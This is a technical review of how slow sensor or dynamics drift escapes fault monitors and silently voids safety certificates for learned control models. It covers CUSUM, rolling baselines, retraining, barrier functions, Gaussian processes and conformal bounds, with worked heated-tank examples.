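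The actual delay was 81 steps, by which point the factor had covered about 40% of its rise. Part of this speed may be due to false alarms. On two other faults, the same detector's scores were hardly better than chance, but it still raised alarms after averages of 73 and about 225 steps.

All these results come from one simulated task and one policy. A 200-step ramp is gradual only relative to a 500-step flight, and a monitor in a plant would process millions of healthy readings before a fault began.

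### The price of a cautious threshold

The ensemble had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to its alarm threshold, which was the highest score it gave any healthy transition in the calibration set. Many scores from faulty flights were higher than their healthy counterparts but still below that threshold.

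The average delay of 326 steps probably means that most flights with the gradual fault ended without an alarm. The benchmark counts a flight without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, so a single alarm about halfway through one of the 20 flights would lower the average to 326. The result confirms that a cautious threshold delays alarms, but it can't show whether caution does more harm when a fault is gradual, because both averages are close to the maximum.

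A lower threshold would have caused many false alarms, especially if the detector had to flag 95% of the steps after the gradual fault began. That target is hard to meet on a ramp because the detector can miss only about 17 of the 334 steps, and by the 17th the factor had covered less than a tenth of its rise. An operator needs one timely alarm rather than an alarm at nearly every step.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tests the effect of the threshold more directly. The experiments use four simulated robots: a running half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. A neural network predicts each robot's next state and stays fixed during the test. After 300 healthy steps, an error in the velocity readings grows steadily for the remaining 700 steps. The main detector smooths the prediction error and raises an alarm if the smoothed error stays more than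 a set number of standard deviations above its average in the healthy steps. Hong ran 80 episodes for every combination of robot, detector setting and drift rate.

For every detector, the detection rate rose from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. A higher threshold moved this range towards faster drifts. According to Hong's fitted formulas, doubling the permitted number of standard deviations multiplies the slowest detectable drift rate by about 1.35 for the half-cheetah and about 2.5 for the ant. Requiring the error to stay high for more steps in a row had a similar effect.

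Slower drifts may have gone undetected because the episodes ended too soon. This is a simpler explanation than Hong's, which is that they are absorbed into normal variation, because neither the model nor the baseline adapts in these tests. At a drift of 0.0003 per step, the reading is off by only 0.21 after 700 steps. A detector that needs an error of 0.21 would therefore appear to have a minimum detectable rate of 0.0003 per step, even if it would have found a drift half as fast in an episode twice as long. A threshold on the size of the error would also explain the sharp cut-off.

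The same issue affects Hong's comparison with an error that swings back and forth. No detector found the swinging error at any strength. But at equal settings, the steady drift ends up 700 times as large as the swinging error's peak. Hong argues that positive and negative errors cancel, but the detectors monitor squared prediction errors, which are never negative and so can't cancel. The small size of the swings probably explains much of the result, but perhaps not all of it, because the ant's most sensitive detectors found steady drifts that reached only about 0.07 yet missed swings of 0.5.

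Using larger neural networks did not make slower drifts detectable either. For the half-cheetah, the average squared error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, but the slowest detectable drift stayed about the same. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' argument that enough neurons can make the smallest detectable fault as small as desired. The test may have been too coarse to settle the matter, because the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) fell by only 24%, and Hong tried 16 drift rates spread between 0.0001 and 0.5 per step.

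An alarm also has to come before the robot fails. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data, but when the hopper's velocity error grew by 0.05 per step, the robot fell after an average of 25 steps and no detector raised an alarm. The hopper is an extreme case, since it fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, and an error that makes a robot fall in 25 steps is not really slow. The half-cheetah and the ant stayed upright.

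### Why cumulative sums disappointed

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each residual exceeds its normal average, after subtracting a small allowance:

new sum = max(0, old sum + residual − normal average − allowance)

CUSUM was not the best detector for the gradual fault, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit that fault. Its average AUROC over all nine faults was 0.495, no better than guessing.

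They attribute such surprises to calibration and to scores that change during a healthy flight. To measure the second effect, they labeled the steps after 166 in healthy flights as faulty. CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.637 on this task, so its sum tends to climb even without a fault. The likely cause is model error. A residual that is normal in one phase of a descent may be above the average for the whole flight. CUSUM accumulates these excesses, so a healthy flight can have as large a total as a faulty one at the same step.

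Hong had the same trouble with CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift, and concluded that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to the prediction errors of learned models. That conclusion seems too strong, because a larger allowance would stop the false alarms, although it would also make CUSUM miss small faults. A baseline that changes with the data can stop the false alarms too, but it creates a different problem when the fault is gradual.

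### A baseline that moves with the drift

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, combines CUSUM with a rolling baseline. The agent is a version of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. It controls a simulated two-legged walker and keeps training throughout. Every 100 frames, the monitor records the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit what happened, and updates a sum S:

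z = (latest loss − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5)

The baseline is 100 earlier recordings, excluding the most recent five. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 8. Yang chose a rolling baseline because the loss also changes slowly while the agent learns, which would cause false alarms with a fixed baseline.

The method works well for a sudden change. When Yang doubled gravity, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in three runs, with no false alarm beforehand. The agent then kept only its latest 10,000 steps of experience and retrained on them. From 30,000 to 90,000 frames after the change, its average reward per episode was 203 points higher than that of an agent that kept all its old data. The benefit was similar after a sudden halving of motor strength, although Yang triggered the response at the known time of the change instead of relying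 on the monitor. When gravity rose by only 50%, however, the agent that discarded old data reached about 716 points, while the one that kept everything recovered to about 900.

Yang leaves gradual drift to future work, but the settings of the test already show what would happen. Suppose the loss rises by s between recordings and its noise has a standard deviation of σ. The recordings in the baseline are on average about 55 recordings old, so the latest loss is about 55s above their average, however long the drift has lasted. The score z therefore levels off near

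z = 55s/σ

The test subtracts 0.5 at each recording, so S tends to grow only if 55s/σ is greater than 0.5, which requires s to exceed about 0.009σ. At s = 0.005σ, the expected change in S is −0.225 per recording, even after 10,000 recordings, when the loss has risen by 50σ.

Noise can still push S over the limit by chance. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from one recording to the next, a standard approximation gives the average time to an alarm:

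| Rise in loss per recording | Level of z | Average recordings until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19,000 |
| 0.001σ | 0.055 | 8,800 |
| 0.005σ | 0.275 | 560 |

At 0.001σ, alarms come only about twice as often as for a healthy agent, so an alarm is weak evidence of a fault. By the time an alarm comes, the loss has typically risen by almost 9σ. With a fixed baseline and the same settings otherwise, it would come within about 500 recordings. Yang also smooths the loss slightly, which makes chance alarms more frequent than in the table.

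A rolling baseline with a simple limit is even less sensitive to a ramp. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) calculate the average errors of DreamerV3's predictions and of its predicted rewards over the next 15 steps. Their system starts retraining when either error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling average.

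Suppose one of these errors climbs in a straight line for longer than the window. Once the ramp fills the window, the latest value is above the window's average by half the climb across the window. But the climb also raises the window's standard deviation to at least 0.29 times that climb. The latest value is therefore at most 0.5/0.29, or 1.7, standard deviations above the average, no matter how steep the climb or how long the window. Apart from noise, the error can reach the limit only near the start of the ramp, and only if it climbs by about 27 times its healthy standard deviation within one window.

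Domberg and Schildbach tested only sudden changes, but one of their tests used a real one-tenth-scale model car. When they moved the agent from simulation to the real car, the prediction error surged, and the agent retrained until it drove steadily. They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly changed. The error for the car's rate of turning peaked clearly, but averaging over all state variables probably hid the peak. If a sudden loss of grip can almost disappear in the average, a slow loss could do so more easily.

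### When the model keeps learning

Retraining acts like a rolling baseline, except that the model itself follows the drift. Suppose engineers refit the heated tank's model every 30 days while the tank's thermometer drifts by 0.002 °C a day. The residual never exceeds 0.06 °C, far below the 1.0 °C threshold, although the thermometer is off by 0.7 °C after a year.

*Staying Alive* (2025), which studies neural networks that update during operation, acknowledges that an updated model can adapt to a faulty sensor by learning to predict its readings. It recommends running fault detection alongside the updates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that retraining after every deviation may teach a model to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. A loose camera mount, for example, needs repair and recalibration. Both papers argue this point without measuring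 how long retraining can hide a fault.

*Position* (2026) shows that retraining is still useful, using a simulated "rusting pendulum" whose friction grows during operation. An agent that stopped learning got worse because it had never learned the larger torques it later needed, while one that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. An operator watching the second agent's reward would see little sign of the rust. If the motor eventually reached its maximum torque, the decline in performance could look sudden, as it did when the tank's weakening heater ran out of spare power.

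Both keeping and discarding old data can cause problems when a machine drifts. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, study agents that repeatedly learn and control a system whose dynamics change between episodes. Their analysis shows that the agent has to limit the influence of outdated data, or its estimates of its own uncertainty become unreliable. A monitor that bases its threshold on those estimates would then set it wrongly. But once the old data are gone, nothing in the model shows how the machine behaved when it was new. *Physical AI* recommends keeping records of commands, measured responses and hardware configurations. Engineers could use these to compare the machine with its original state even after the model has adapted.

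Better adaptation could also make faults harder to detect. *ε-WM* (2026) presents a model that adapts to both fast and slow changes, and tests it in simulations of two robot arms and a hopper, with slow drift as one of six kinds of change. Across these tests, the model's prediction error was 6.6% to 36.2% lower than that of the closest of ten competing models. The tests did not measure fault detection. A model that accurately predicts how a worn machine behaves leaves a smaller residual, so a monitor would need some other reference to detect the wear.

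### Results that go against the predictions

Retraining hides a gradual change only if it keeps up with that change. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model of a 3D-printing process in which the nozzle rises continuously. The monitor raised another alarm at step 4,871, although nobody had added a new disturbance. Earlier retraining had used data from a limited range of nozzle heights, and the predictions got worse as the nozzle moved beyond that range. Retraining again improved them. But the nozzle rises in normal operation, and the method does not distinguish a change in the process from a move into unfamiliar conditions. An operator looking for wear would have had to rule out this harmless cause first.

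*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a test that ran real flight software on a simulated drone and gradually increased the bias of its motion sensors. The monitor compared predicted with observed changes in the drone's state, combined the differences over a window and adjusted its threshold during flight. It gave a warning while the drone was still flying normally with only small errors in its path, and it avoided false alarms during normal flight and abrupt manoeuvres. This shows that a gradual fault can be found before it affects performance, at least in a single simulated flight. A real drone would be a harder test because its healthy behaviour also changes slowly with temperature, repairs and ordinary ageing.

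Small changes are also easier to detect if they persist and the reference stays fixed. In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) changed the probabilities that an agent in a simulated maze would slip sideways. They compared the routes from 1,000 runs in the changed maze with those from 1,000 runs in the original, using ten measures of how much two sequences differ. Seven of the ten detected the smallest change, and none reported a change when there was none. But each change stayed at full size for all 1,000 runs, so the test doesn't show how soon the measures would detect one that was still growing.

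### Slow changes in real robots

Experiments on real robots have so far provided little evidence about whether gradual drift can be detected. *Learning-Based Dynamics Modeling and Robust Control for Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots* (2026) uses a learned model of a flexible robot arm that motors bend by pulling on tendons. It sets aside 27,975 steps of data from a separate day to check how accurately the model predicts despite drift over time. It does not test whether a monitor would notice the drift.

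*From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a possible slow change in a humanoid robot that performs dances of up to 9.7 minutes. With the same policy, the robot wandered further from its starting position than it had three months earlier. The most likely cause was a change in the calibration of its joints and motion sensor, but the experimenters did not isolate the cause. The robot never fell, and the wandering was mainly a practical problem on stage. Two sets of trials three months apart cannot show whether the calibration changed gradually or suddenly.

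## What happens to a safety guarantee when the dynamics drift slowly?

Drift that a monitor misses can also void a controller's safety certificate, because the proof no longer holds once the model error exceeds the assumed bound.

### Where the error bound enters the proof

A common form of certificate is the control barrier function. It gives each state x a safety margin h(x), which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the heated tank with its limit of 65 °C, h is 65 minus the water temperature. The controller may choose an action u only if the learned model F predicts a large enough margin at the next step:

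h(F(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x) + L · Δ

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the system may use up its margin. Δ is the bound on the model's error per step, and L is the most by which h can change when the state changes by one unit. For the tank, L is 1. *Safe Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2025) likewise assumes a bounded disturbance and a limit on how steeply h can change. The proof takes four steps:

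1. The true next state differs from the prediction F(x, u) by at most Δ.
2. The true next margin is therefore at least h(F(x, u)) − L·Δ.
3. By the controller's condition, this is at least (1 − γ)·h(x).
4. If the present margin is zero or more, so is the next one, and the argument repeats at every later step.

Suppose Δ is 0.05 °C and γ is 0.2. At 60 °C the margin is 5, so the next predicted margin must be at least 4.05, and the controller may heat the water to 60.95 °C. At 64.9 °C it has to cool the water to 64.87 °C or less. The bound also lowers the highest steady temperature the tank can hold to 64.75 °C, because h ≥ 0.8h + 0.05 requires a margin of at least 0.25.

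Only step 1 of the proof uses the bound, but that step must hold every time the controller acts. If the error exceeds Δ by a small amount ε, the proof fails, but any safety violation may be small. The margin satisfies h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) − L·ε, so it can't fall below −L·ε/γ as long as the controller can still meet its condition. With an excess error of 0.04 °C, the water could reach 65.2 °C.

### The silent interval

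The following calculation of how long the proof can be void before an alarm is this report's own. Suppose the error grows at s per hour and the measurement noise in the residual never exceeds ν. To avoid false alarms, a monitor that checks single readings then needs a threshold of Δ + ν.

The certificate's assumption fails when the error passes Δ. At that moment the noise may be −ν, which leaves the residual at Δ − ν. The alarm is certain only when the error minus ν exceeds Δ + ν, that is, when the error exceeds Δ + 2ν. The proof can therefore be void without warning for

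(Δ + 2ν − Δ) / s = 2ν/s

With Δ = 0.05, ν = 0.02 and s = 0.001 an hour, the silent interval lasts up to 40 hours. At ten times the drift rate, it lasts up to 4 hours. The interval reaches 40 hours only if the noise stays at one end of its range, as an uncorrected calibration error might. If the noise is independent from one hourly reading to the next and uniformly distributed between its limits, half of the alarms at the slower rate come within about 7 hours.

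A fault that model error hides doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the proof depends on the total error, which stays within Δ while the fault and the model error cancel. A maintenance engineer still has to tell them apart.

The designer can also close the silent interval fairly easily by leaving the alarm threshold at 0.07 and building the certificate with a bound of 0.09. An alarm then always comes by the time the certificate's assumption fails, and the tank's highest steady temperature drops only from 64.75 to 64.55 °C. Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.03 would also work, but then a healthy model with an error just above 0.01 could set off the alarm.

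All of this assumes an accurate sensor. If the thermometer drifts, the model starts each prediction from a wrong reading and compares the result with another reading wrong by nearly the same amount, so the residual can stay small while the water passes 65 °C.

### Monitoring the certificate's own condition

A monitor can also test the certificate directly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with random disturbances. The certificate is a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never increases from one step to the next, a run that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

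The monitor tracks how much B actually changes at each step, δ, and updates a score M that starts at 1:

new M = old M · (1 + λ·δ)

λ works like the size of a bet that B will rise, and the monitor sets it before observing the change. If the certificate is valid, such bets can't win on average, and the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at M = 20 thus has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% per run. In a test on a robot policy that takes camera images and instructions, combining the monitors with a preset intervention led to fewer unsafe runs, and the monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

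The method needs no bound on the drift rate, but a small violation takes time to detect. If B rises on average by a tenth of its step-to-step standard deviation, the logarithm of M can grow by about 0.005 per step at best, by the same arithmetic as for a small jump in noise, so it needs about 600 steps to reach log 20. A 500-step run would often end without an alarm, and M restarts from 1 in the next run. A drift that develops over many runs therefore has to become strong enough to trigger an alarm within a single run. An operator could carry M over from one run to the next, but would then have to set the false-alarm rate for the whole series.

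### States the controller no longer visits

Both kinds of monitor check only the states the machine passes through. Suppose engineers collected data on the tank up to 65 °C, but the tank has since run at 50 °C. Some changes would show at both temperatures, but limescale and pump wear show mainly under heavy load. The model's error near 65 °C, where the certificate matters most, could then grow for months without producing a residual.

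A model that estimates its own uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Many learned dynamics models with proofs attached are Gaussian processes, which predict both a value and a standard deviation for every state and action z. The formula for the variance is

variance at z = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

The kernel k measures how closely the values at two points are related, k(z) contains the kernel values between z and each past data point, K contains those between all pairs of past points, and σ² is the noise variance. The formula depends on where the machine took readings, but not on when it took them or what values it recorded. As Iten and colleagues explain, the variance reflects only statistical uncertainty about a function assumed not to change.

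Suppose the model's initial standard deviation for the tank is 1 °C, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and there are 100 readings at one high temperature. The model's standard deviation at that temperature falls to 0.02 °C and stays there however old the readings are. If the true behaviour drifts by 0.001 °C an hour, after 1,000 hours the prediction is off by 1 °C, or fifty standard deviations.

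Backup controllers make this problem more pressing. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) evaluates an action partly by predicting where a backup controller would then take the system, and tightens the safety conditions to allow for errors in the model's parameters. If the backup controller seldom runs, there is little recent data along the path that the safety proof relies on. The paper's error bound can also become very conservative when the prediction extends far ahead or the parameters are poorly known.

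### Widening the bound as the data age

The simplest repair is to assume a maximum drift rate, s̄, and to let the bound grow with the age of the data:

Δ(age) = Δ₀ + s̄ · age

This also works in unvisited states because it needs no new readings there. The cost is a shrinking safe region. For the tank, with Δ₀ = 0.05, s̄ = 0.001 an hour and γ = 0.2:

| Age of the data | Error bound | Highest steady temperature allowed |
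|---|---|---|
| New | 0.05 °C | 64.75 °C |
| 40 hours | 0.09 °C | 64.55 °C |
| 200 hours | 0.25 °C | 63.75 °C |
| 1,000 hours | 1.05 °C | 59.75 °C |

After six weeks without new data, the controller could no longer justify holding the water at its usual 60 °C.

If the true drift is faster than assumed, a growing bound fails later than a fixed one, but the failure can go undetected for longer. At a true rate of 0.002 an hour, the error passes a fixed bound of 0.05 after 25 hours, and an alarm set at 0.07 is certain only after 45, a gap of 20 hours. If the bound and the alarm threshold rise together, the bound fails after 50 hours and the alarm is certain only after 90, a gap of 40 hours.

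*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to choosing machine settings. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, keeps an interval for the safety margin of each setting. At every step it widens the old interval by the most that the margin could have changed, then keeps only the part consistent with the latest Gaussian process estimate. A setting counts as safe if the lower end of the interval is still positive after subtracting further allowances for time and for distance from known settings. Unlike the older algorithm SafeOpt, TVSafeOpt can withdraw a setting it once judged safe.

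On a simulated station of three gas compressors that degrade under changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. But they covered 40.0% less of the region that was actually safe, and TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best possible performance was 74.9% higher.

According to the theorem, TVSafeOpt's safe sets should with high probability contain no unsafe settings, so at least one assumption probably failed in this test. The drift bound is a likely candidate. Li and colleagues say that such constants are hard to estimate in practice, and offer a version that uses only the Gaussian process instead. The theorem doesn't cover this version, but the experiments seem to have used it, since the parameters listed for a second, artificial test problem include no drift bound.

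Other methods take the rate of change as given. Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, design a controller that plans several steps ahead and keeps a set of possible values for an unknown offset. They assume the designer knows the offset's maximum rate of change. In *From Space to Time* (2025), the set of possible disturbances grows linearly with time at a given rate, and that set can be "learned a priori or expertly-chosen".

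*Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) gives a reason to assume a bound on how fast the dynamics change. Adaptive control is practical only if the machine changes more slowly than it responds to its inputs. This argument is sound but doesn't supply a useful number. A tank that settles within a day could change noticeably in a week and still meet the condition, but a safety certificate that has to last for months needs a much tighter limit.

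Past data may provide better evidence. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) studies fixed predictors whose input data drift. One of them uses data from an array of gas sensors, with 128 features and ten batches in time order. Landers used data collected before deployment to estimate four directions in which the features tended to drift, then trained the predictor to react less to changes along them. This worked better than using any of ten random sets of directions. So early data can indicate the direction of drift, at least for these sensors. A certificate would also need the drift's maximum speed, which is harder to establish because the machine may later wear faster than it ever has.

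A rate bound can also weaken fault detection. The set-membership monitor raised its alarm because two readings gave ranges for the heat loss that did not overlap, 49.75–50.25 and 49.14–49.63 watts per degree. If the heat loss may change by up to 0.01 a day and the second reading comes 30 days later, the first range widens to 49.45–50.55. It then overlaps the second range, so the monitor raises no alarm.

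### Gaussian processes that include time

A time-varying Gaussian process handles ageing data inside the model. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) describes a form in which the unknown function changes at each step by mixing in a little of a new random function. In the usual notation,

f(next) = √(1 − ε) · f(now) + √ε · g

where g is a fresh random function of the same kind. The kernel then has two factors, one for the distance between two states and one for the time between two readings, (1 − ε) raised to half the number of steps between them. Old readings gradually lose their influence, and the standard deviation in an unvisited state rises again.

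ε serves as the assumed drift rate, but the model represents drift as random wandering rather than a steady trend. In the tank example, with an initial standard deviation of 1 °C, the uncertainty from ageing is at first about √(ε · age), so it grows with the square root of time, while a steady drift grows in proportion to time. With ε = 0.00001 an hour, the standard deviation after 1,000 hours is only about 0.1 °C, while the drift is 1 °C. To keep that drift within two standard deviations, ε has to be nearly 30 times as large. With that larger value, two standard deviations are about 0.2 °C after 40 hours, when the drift is only 0.04 °C. A value of ε that suits old data is therefore too cautious for recent data, at least when the drift is steady.

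The alternative is to keep an ordinary Gaussian process and delete old data. Iten and colleagues analyse two ways of doing so: a full reset every H episodes, and a sliding window that keeps only the latest w episodes. In both cases they prove that, with high probability,

model error ≤ β · (standard deviation) + ξ · (total change in the dynamics since the oldest retained data)

The factor β depends on the noise and on how complicated the dynamics are. The factor ξ increases with the number of retained episodes, so keeping old data worsens the bound both by adding more drift and by multiplying that drift by a larger number.

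Deleting data makes the model's uncertainty about unvisited states more realistic, but it may also make those states impossible to certify. If every reading near 65 °C is deleted, the tank model's standard deviation there returns to 1 °C. A bound of two standard deviations would then be 2 °C, and the highest steady temperature that could be certified would be 55 °C.

The second term of the inequality can't be calculated from the retained data, because it contains the true change in the dynamics. Iten and colleagues assume a "variation budget", a limit on the total change over all episodes. Their strongest performance result assumes that this budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The change per episode then has to keep falling, so that around the hundredth episode it is a tenth of what it was around the tenth. Wear at a constant rate doesn't meet this condition, and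 for such wear their bound doesn't guarantee that the average shortfall from the best possible performance will disappear.

### What adaptive conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound for the next one. If 90% of past errors were below 0.05, then 0.05 is roughly a 90% bound, provided that the order of the errors doesn't matter. Drift violates this condition. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods that anticipate a shift from methods that react to it.

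*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) shows how to allow for a shift in advance. If the shift can't change the probability of any event by more than δ percentage points, a designer who wants 90% coverage uses the level that (90 + δ)% of past errors stay below. Suppose wear changed those probabilities by up to 0.1 percentage points a day. After 50 days the designer would need the 95% level, and after 100 days no finite bound would guarantee 90% coverage. The designer also has to know δ, and *Conformal Policy Control* reports that such quantities are hard to evaluate, which has held back practical use.

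Adaptive conformal prediction reacts instead. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, start from a simple rule for the bound q, with a target miss rate α and a step size η:

- after a miss, q rises by η·(1 − α)
- after an error within the bound, q falls by η·α

The guarantee is that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, however fast the errors change, as long as they stay below some finite limit. But this applies only to the average over time. Misses can cluster, for instance in every emergency manoeuvre, and still make up only 10% of all predictions.

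A steady drift shows how much the average can hide. For q to keep pace with errors that grow by s per step, the share of misses, m, has to satisfy η·(m − α) = s, which gives

m = α + s/η

With α = 10%, s = 0.001 and η = 0.01, 20% of prediction errors exceed the bound for as long as the drift continues. At ten times the drift rate, q rises too slowly and soon every error exceeds it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because errors below a finite limit can't grow forever, and the average miss rate recovers once the drift stops. A larger η reduces the extra misses but makes the bound fluctuate more.

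Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a related method to decide when a controller should hand over to a learned safe policy. It adjusts the target miss rate and then reads the bound off the full record of past errors. After T steps, the average miss rate differs from its target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λ·T)

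where α₁ is the starting value and λ the learning rate. With α₁ and the target both at 10% and λ = 0.01, the guarantee after 1,000 steps is only that misses make up at most 19.1%. After 100 steps it is worthless.

Steadily growing errors are a problem for this version. If errors climb with little noise, each one exceeds all earlier ones, so any finite bound taken from the record is too low. The rule can reach its 10% target only by making the bound infinite about 90% of the time, which hands control to the fallback policy each time. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft". It covers the learned estimate of safety rather than safety itself, and it doesn't certify that the fallback policy is safe. In two simulated driving tasks, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

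Cherenson and Panagou tested their method on a simulated quadcopter that had five seconds to fly through a narrow gap in gusting wind, while a neural network adapted to the unknown forces. The target coverage was 90%:

| Version | Share of the time the bound held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal bound, network adapts | 98.77% | Passes through the gap |
| Adaptive conformal bound, network fixed | 94.0% | Margin too wide for the gap |
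| Bound from a disturbance observer | 50% | Hits an obstacle |

The controller plans half a second ahead and needs a bound on the force error throughout that time, but the method measures only the error's accumulated effect. To derive the bound from that measurement, Cherenson and Panagou assume a limit on how fast the force error can change. They don't say how to obtain this limit, and hope to relax the assumption in future work. The limit is important in gusting wind, but less so for wear, which hardly changes anything in half a second. The five-second test flight shows that the method can cope with fast changes, but it is too short to test a long-run guarantee or a slow fault.

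The adaptive bound misses slow faults, as a rolling baseline does, because it grows with the wear. To catch them, an engineer can record q when the machine is new and set a fixed ceiling for it, since a bound that has doubled in a year is evidence of drift.

### Refitting on a schedule

Re-identification means fitting the model again to new data, and a schedule for it follows from an assumed drift rate. If a newly fitted model is accurate to within Δ₀ and the certificate allows an error of Δ, the longest safe interval is

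(Δ − Δ₀) / s̄

The tank's new model has an error of 0.05, and the certificate allows an error of up to 0.09. If drift adds 0.001 an hour, engineers have to refit the model every 40 hours. A certificate that allows an error of 0.25 extends this to 200 hours but lowers the highest steady temperature to 63.75 °C.

Refitting too often also hurts, because each model is then fitted to less data. Iten and colleagues' performance bound for resets every H episodes has one term that shrinks like 1/√H and another that grows like H^(3/2) times the total drift. Ignoring slowly varying factors, the best H is proportional to one over the square root of the drift per episode. If the drift is ten times slower, the best reset period is therefore only about three times longer. In their experiments, they tuned the reset period rather than deriving it from a known drift rate.

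One of these experiments used a real radio-controlled car that learned to slide into a parking space. From episode 14, the experimenters gradually lowered its maximum throttle. After 30 episodes, the agent that reset its data could still park, while the agent that kept all its data could not. In the simulated tests, the limit on the controls decayed exponentially towards a fixed value, so the drift slowed and the total change was limited. Wear that continues or speeds up would be a harder test. The experiments measured performance but did not check whether a safety certificate remained valid.

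The schedule keeps the certificate valid only if the drift is no faster than assumed. The jackscrew nut on Flight 261 wore about twelve times as fast as its designers expected. If the tank drifted twelve times faster than assumed, the error would pass 0.09 after little more than three hours, and the certificate would be void for most of the 40-hour interval. In states that the controller visits, a monitor with its alarm at 0.07 would catch this in time, even if the drift rate were unknown. In other states, the certificate depends entirely on the schedule and the assumed rate, and the schedule helps only if engineers drive the machine into those states to collect the new data. An accurate drift rate therefore matters most in the states with the least data for estimating it.
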